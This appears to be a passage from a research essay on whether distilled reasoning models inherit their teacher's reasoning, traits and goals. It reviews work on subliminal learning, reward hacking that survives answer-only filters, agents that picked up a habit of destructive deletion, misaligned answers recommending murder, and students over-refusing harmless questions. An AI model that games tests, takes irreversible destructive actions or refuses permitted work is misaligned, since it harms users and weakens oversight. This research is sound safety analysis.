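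Human response times are an indirect guide to whether a student reasons like its teacher. The same study includes a more relevant measure, the correlation between each model's output lengths and R1's across problems. This averaged 0.32 for the students and 0.39 for the instruction-tuned models, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.09). The study doesn't report the correlation between two runs of R1, so it is unclear how high a perfect copy would score. Still, one would expect students trained on hundreds of thousands of R1's traces to score clearly higher than the instruction-tuned models.

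Hu and colleagues blame the training objective, which gives filler words the same weight as crucial steps, whereas in reinforcement learning a long trace earns a reward only if it ends in a correct answer. Their explanation is plausible because a trace's length can depend on a few decisions to stop or go on. If a student got one such decision badly wrong, adding 1 nat of loss, its average loss over a 6,100-token trace would rise by only 0.00016 nats. Hu and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, training only on traces with verified correct answers, but DeepSeek had already filtered its reasoning traces this way.

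On the predictor view, these differences could be estimation errors by students that haven't reached the minimum of their loss. They are a bigger problem for the argument from equal policies, because a student that puts its effort into different problems doesn't have its teacher's policy, even where both get the right answer. They are weak evidence about internal computation, since a weak predictor and an agent with poor judgement could both write too much on easy problems. The students' reasoning probably still helps them, since their average accuracy on syllogisms was 96.4%, compared with 83.9% for the instruction-tuned models.

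### The structure of a trace

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the structure of traces and found more resemblance to the teacher. A language model converted each trace into a tree of partial solutions and a path through it. Each move along the path is a calculation, a check, or a return to an earlier point to try something else. In the trace about S₁₂, the geometric picture and the Lagrange multipliers would be two branches, and the teacher backtracks to get from one to the other. People who inspected the conversions of MATH-500 traces judged about 80% to be correct.

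The similarity of two trees is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of nodes one must add or delete to turn one tree into the other and n is the number of nodes in the larger tree. If deleting two nodes from a tree of eight produces the other tree, the similarity is 0.75. To compare paths, Zeng and colleagues recorded how often each kind of move follows each other kind and measured how far apart these frequencies are for two traces. A similarity of 1 again means the frequencies are the same. In Game of 24, the second task in the table, the task is to combine four numbers into 24.

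| Comparison | 14B student and base | 14B student and R1 | 32B student and base | 32B student and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, MATH-500 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.745 | 0.716 |
| Trees, Game of 24 | 0.354 | 0.426 | 0.294 | 0.435 |
| Moves, MATH-500 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.879 |
| Moves, Game of 24 | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.834 | 0.893 |

The students resemble R1 more than they resemble their base models in seven of the eight comparisons. On MATH-500, though, the closer resemblance to R1 is almost entirely in the pattern of reasoning moves. The students check and backtrack much as R1 does, but how they break a problem into parts is about as close to the base model's approach as to R1's.

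A model can pick up R1's pattern of moves without reasoning better. When Zeng and colleagues put up to three R1 traces into the prompts of two ordinary language models, the models' moves became steadily more like R1's, but their accuracy didn't consistently improve. The measures also don't capture the content of each step, so two traces that use different mathematics can have identical trees.

These results are compatible with the study of trace lengths, because students could learn which moves R1 makes, and in roughly what order, without learning how many a problem needs. A predictor trained briefly might well end up this way, since each trace contains many examples of checking and backtracking but only one stopping point. For someone who judges agency by policy, the students are partial copies that match R1's moves more closely than its judgement of how many to make. Similar moves could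 still come from different processes, which matters to someone who judges agency by internal computation.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the students propose more solutions per problem than their base models, but often get a smaller share of them right. On Game of 24, the extra attempts more than make up for the lower success rate per attempt. This is what one would expect if a student acquired a stronger model's tendency to try several approaches without all of its skill at carrying them out.

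## Whether the teacher's traits and goals pass to the student

A student can also pick up traits unrelated to the problems in the traces, such as a favourite animal or a readiness to cheat. If the teacher's text openly displays the trait, any good predictor of that text should reproduce it. But students have acquired traits from text in which neither people nor language models could find any sign of them, which is harder to explain as prediction.

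### Traits in lists of numbers

A student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that never mentions it, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. From 30,000 replies, they discarded any that contained more than numbers and simple punctuation, then kept 10,000 of the rest at random. They trained a fresh copy of the model on these replies without telling it anything about owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

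In the main experiment, students trained on their teachers' lists moved towards the teachers' choices for all ten animals and trees. Lists from a teacher with no instruction, or from teachers told to love other animals, did not have this effect. Short Python programs also passed on preferences, even after GPT-4.1 had checked them for subtle references to the animal or tree.

Misalignment, here meaning answers that endorse harm or crime, passed to students in the same way. Earlier research had shown that a model trained to write insecure code becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on such code and had it write number lists, from which they removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time. The rate was below 1% for students of two control teachers,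 one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code requested for educational purposes.

The experiment closest to DeepSeek's distillation used written reasoning about grade-school mathematics. The researchers dropped every solution that had a wrong answer or that GPT-4.1 rated even slightly suspicious. This removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, compared with 12% and 23% for the controls. About 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned, and some recommended murder. DeepSeek's filter checked answers, language and format, so it would have been less likely to stop such a trait.

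To test whether a model could find a clue about owls by reading the data, Cloud and colleagues put the same number lists into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt, up to the entire dataset, and asked for its favourite animal. Its preference for the teacher's animal did not reliably rise, although it had risen when the model was trained on the lists. A model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance.

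### Why the starting weights matter

The effect also depended on which model did the learning. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably pass preferences to each other through their lists. Among four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, and these two reportedly started from the same weights.

A theorem in the paper explains why shared weights help. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights a small distance ε in the direction u. The student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs x. With a squared-error loss, the student's step s satisfies

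$$s\cdot u = 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i\big(\nabla_\theta f_i(x)\cdot u\big)^2\Big] + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

where f_i(x) is the network's i-th output and ∇f_i(x)·u is how fast that output changes as the weights move along u. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction or, in exceptional cases, at right angles to it. If the teacher's change came from training to prefer owls, the student's step also makes it prefer owls more, even if every input is about numbers. The same result holds for the usual loss on probabilities.

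For example, suppose raising one weight by 1 adds 1 to the score for "574" and 2 to the score for "owl". Training the teacher to output "owl" more often raises the weight by 0.1, which also makes "574" more likely. A student with the same connections is trained to match the new score for "574", and if its first step raises the weight by 0.05, its score for "owl" goes up by 0.1. In a network where raising that weight lowers the score for "owl", the same step would make the student less likely to output "owl".

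The proof does not hold when the teacher and student start from different weights. To a first approximation, the student's step is then the same as if the teacher had never acquired the trait. The theorem covers only one small step towards the teacher's full outputs, whereas the experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered text. It also does not cover the main owl teachers, because they got their preference from an instruction that left their weights unchanged. However, teachers trained to like an animal passed on their preference too.

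Cloud and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave it extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then trained a student on images of random noise to match only the teacher's extra outputs. A student that started from the teacher's initial weights learned to recognise digits. A student with different initial weights learned only part of the skill, and only if it had first learned to imitate the untrained teacher's outputs. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the one-step explanation to many steps in this digit task.

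### R1 and its students

DeepSeek's students started from Qwen and Llama models, and their teacher started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. In an earlier summary of their work on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, which would rule it out for DeepSeek's students.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can also occur between different models, though far more weakly. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, for which they could vary the initial weights, the training data and the order of the data. Across many training settings, they counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

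| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| A Pythia and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A weak hidden influence on DeepSeek's students is therefore possible. Traces are richer than number lists, and Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text. Such text may carry some meaning that the filters miss, which a student could pick up without having its teacher's weights.

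R1 itself, by contrast, started from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, as the checkpoint whose traces it trained on, so the conditions for strong subliminal learning were present. Subliminal learning is less likely from R1-Zero's "cold start" traces because they were rewritten, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing destroys the hidden signal.

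R1 and the six smaller students trained on the same samples, but only R1 shared the teacher's base model. If the teacher had a trait that its traces didn't reveal, one would expect to find it in R1 before the last stage of reinforcement learning, but to find little of it in the Qwen and Llama students. This comparison would distinguish hidden transfer from ordinary imitation.

On-policy distillation may make shared weights less important. When Tang and colleagues used it with ordinary text, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, with teachers of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Among models with 160 million parameters, a shared base gave no consistent advantage. This method trains the student on the probability the teacher assigns to "bear" even where the word doesn't appear in the text, so the signal is less hidden. When training used only the teacher's ten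 most likely tokens at each point, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer. Developers who finish their flagship models with on-policy distillation therefore have more reason to worry about unwanted traits than those who train on stored traces from an unrelated model.

### Rival accounts of the mechanism

Researchers disagreed during 2026 about how subliminal learning works, and even about whether it is more than a side effect of one training technique. The technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction to it:

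$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here B and A are two narrow matrices, the rank r is their width and α sets the size of the correction.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B first rises and then falls as the LoRA rank increases. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but neither transferred when training updated all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt and 12.9% of the time with an empty one. The rate before training was 8.9%.

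Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed that the student learns a steering vector for the trait. They measured the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by an instruction such as "You love cats". A model given this shift without the instruction passed on the preference through its number lists, while an instructed teacher with the shift removed passed on almost none. The students' activations moved in a similar direction during training, and undoing this change removed more than half of the trait. As this account predicts, students didn't learn preferences from number lists for four animals that the vector couldn't make the model name.

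Hadley and Gultepe asked why number lists should carry information about animals. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or the link might be an accident of the weights, like the shared weight in the "574" example. To distinguish these explanations, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should obscure meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1. This favours the accidental explanation, although they accept that noise need not be the only cause.

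Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with both of the other accounts. They found very strong transfer in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had found none. They also found no sign of a steering vector in students of instructed teachers. Part of the disagreement with Blank and colleagues could come from the choice of vector, since Hadley and Gultepe looked for one derived from questions about the animal, while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the teacher's own instruction. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a vector directly on the instructed teacher's lists, and that failed too.

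Tang and colleagues then showed transfer in a Pythia model by training all its weights with plain gradient descent. This contradicts the claim that the effect needs low-rank training, and Blank and colleagues' claim that it needs an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately. However, the model had only 160 million parameters, and strong transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students' general language ability suffered.

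The signal may also take different forms in different models. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared at the start of a reply. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano.

Calling the effect an artefact is therefore too strong, though it is clearly fragile. The other two explanations are largely compatible. A student could learn a steering vector because accidental links in its weights connect that vector to certain numbers. For R1, the main uncertainty is how much transfer occurs when a developer updates all the weights of a very large model. None of these studies tested that.

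### Cheating that the filter misses

Traits can also pass through reasoning that anyone can read. For reasoning models, the most relevant trait is reward hacking, or getting a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by altering the tests a program has to pass. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms in a simple environment that models which learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning also become more misaligned on other tests. A teacher trained with rewards could therefore pass on broader misalignment as well as reward hacking.

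In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming answers that cheated by changing tests, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. They then tested it for deception in other situations, such as lying about its use of tools and undermining oversight. They report some misaligned behaviour, which they treat as suggestive evidence that the cheating generalises. The training used only next-token prediction on finished answers, so a student can pick up such tendencies without receiving rewards.

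Removing cheating answers from the training data may not be enough to stop a student from learning to cheat. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, describes a model that wrote solutions under a prompt encouraging it to cheat. The researchers kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on them without that prompt. The model then cheated more often than before. Half of the reasoning traces in the training data included a reference to a test case, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. The student could have learned a way of thinking about tests from these traces, even though the answers passed every check. Teacher and student were also the same model, so hidden transfer may have contributed.

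This is a risk for any filter that mainly checks final answers, as DeepSeek's did. A follow-up paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming*, reports that reversing the contrast between the prompt used to write the data and the one used in training reduced cheating.

### A habit of deleting things

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) studied models that act through software tools. The researchers trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. The teacher then carried out 400 harmless tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers discarded every record that mentioned deletion or any of a long list of related words, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest.

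The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the student could delete the item or do something reversible like archiving it. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the student could look up information and its actions took effect, it permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

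Students of a teacher trained to take only reversible actions also became more destructive, so some of the first result comes from training on short action plans of any kind. That general effect disappeared once the models could investigate before acting, but the effect of the deletion habit remained. Three students of the same design also varied widely, choosing a destructive action first between 8.8% and 59.8% of the time.

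The student's average deletion rate rose in every pairing, including one in which a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student. R1's checkpoint and its Qwen students also come from different model families. However, the comparison was with the untrained student, so some of the rise may come from training on action plans in general. The filter could also have left signs of the habit in the data. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's records but almost none of the controls', so the remaining records were an unusual selection, even if each looked harmless.

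### Safety tests of DeepSeek's students

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared four of DeepSeek's students with instruction-tuned models from the same families. The table gives averages in percent.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned models | DeepSeek's students |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers, ordinary prompts | 4.91 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyped answers, prompts that encourage bias in general | 1.82 | 8.75 |
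| Toxicity score, ordinary prompts | 17.72 | 20.28 |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.14 | 52.49 |
| Refusals to answer harmless moral questions | 0.52 | 32.00 |
| Private data leaked after examples of leaking | 96.53 | 49.70 |

The paper also reports that safety fell from 80% to 20% on requests designed to elicit harmful answers. The students were therefore worse on most measures but much better at protecting private data. The paper's main results include even larger drops in ethics and privacy, but those come from a different group of reasoning models.

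Kini and colleagues suggest that the students may have inherited biases from their teacher, but they didn't test this on R1 or on the checkpoint that wrote the training traces. None of the four students started from an instruction-tuned model, although the study describes such models as matched baselines. The smallest student, for instance, started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but was compared with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A student may therefore refuse fewer harmful requests because it never had the safety training that the other model received. Its teacher probably had little tendency to refuse that it could pass on, since DeepSeek added rewards for harmlessness only after the checkpoint had written the traces.

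The figures can help someone choose between a distilled and an instruction-tuned model. Finding out what the teacher passed on would require testing the teacher, the student and the student's actual starting model on the same questions.

### Preferences, habits and goals

Naming the owl as a favourite animal requires only a change in how a model answers one type of question. There is strong evidence that such preferences can pass to students, especially students with the same base model as their teacher. Most misaligned answers in the experiments by Cloud and colleagues also show only a change in how the student answers questions. A student that recommends murder to someone who says they are bored has learned to talk in a disturbing way, but the test gave it no opportunity to act.

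The deletion experiment shows that a teacher's habits can pass to its student, and the reward hacking experiments give weaker evidence of this. In both, the student repeated a kind of action the teacher had learned, in tasks that encouraged it.

A student with a goal would change its actions when that was necessary to reach the same outcome. If Dang and colleagues' student had the goal of removing files, it should look for another way when the delete command is missing, such as overwriting them, and it should avoid a command called "delete" that only moves files to an archive. A student with only a habit would try the familiar command in both cases. None of the experiments described here included such a test, so they don't establish that a goal passed from teacher to student. The deletion experiment comes closest, because the student still destroyed things after it had a chance to investigate.

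The distinction matters for DeepSeek's student models because their high scores could come from habits in this sense. Testing this would require blocking their usual methods of reaching a correct answer and seeing whether they find new ones.

### Can a predictor theory explain hidden transfer?

The same next-token probabilities minimize the loss on a number list for every student, whatever its starting weights, and these probabilities don't determine what the student should say about animals. A theory based only on the minimum of the loss therefore can't explain why training on the lists gives GPT-4.1 nano a preference for owls but barely affects Qwen.

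The persona account could explain the difference if GPT-4.1 nano can already simulate an owl lover, and its owl lover writes slightly different numbers from its usual Assistant. The teacher would then be the same model playing that character, so the student could predict the lists better by becoming more like its own owl lover. An advantage of only 0.001 nats per token would add up to 300 nats over 300,000 tokens. Qwen's owl lover would write different numbers, so becoming more like that character would not help Qwen predict the lists. Similarly, Blank and colleagues found that adding a model's own steering vector for a trait helped it predict number lists from its own biased copy much more reliably than lists from another model.

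If the model treated the lists as evidence about their author, it should also have leaned towards owls when the whole dataset was in its prompt. It didn't, which weakens this explanation. The inference seems to happen only through changes to the weights. Explaining hidden transfer therefore requires facts about how gradient descent changes a particular network, as well as facts about the text being predicted. That fits the view that a student's nature depends on its internal computation, because two students with the same loss on the same lists can differ in traits that don't appear in the lists.

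Shared starting weights also strengthen the argument that a copy of an agent is an agent. Traces cover only a small part of all possible situations, but when teacher and student start from the same weights, training on those traces can make the student more like the teacher in other situations too. R1 started from the same weights as the checkpoint that produced its traces, so it is a better candidate for a copy of that checkpoint than the Qwen and Llama students, even though all of them were trained to predict the same text.
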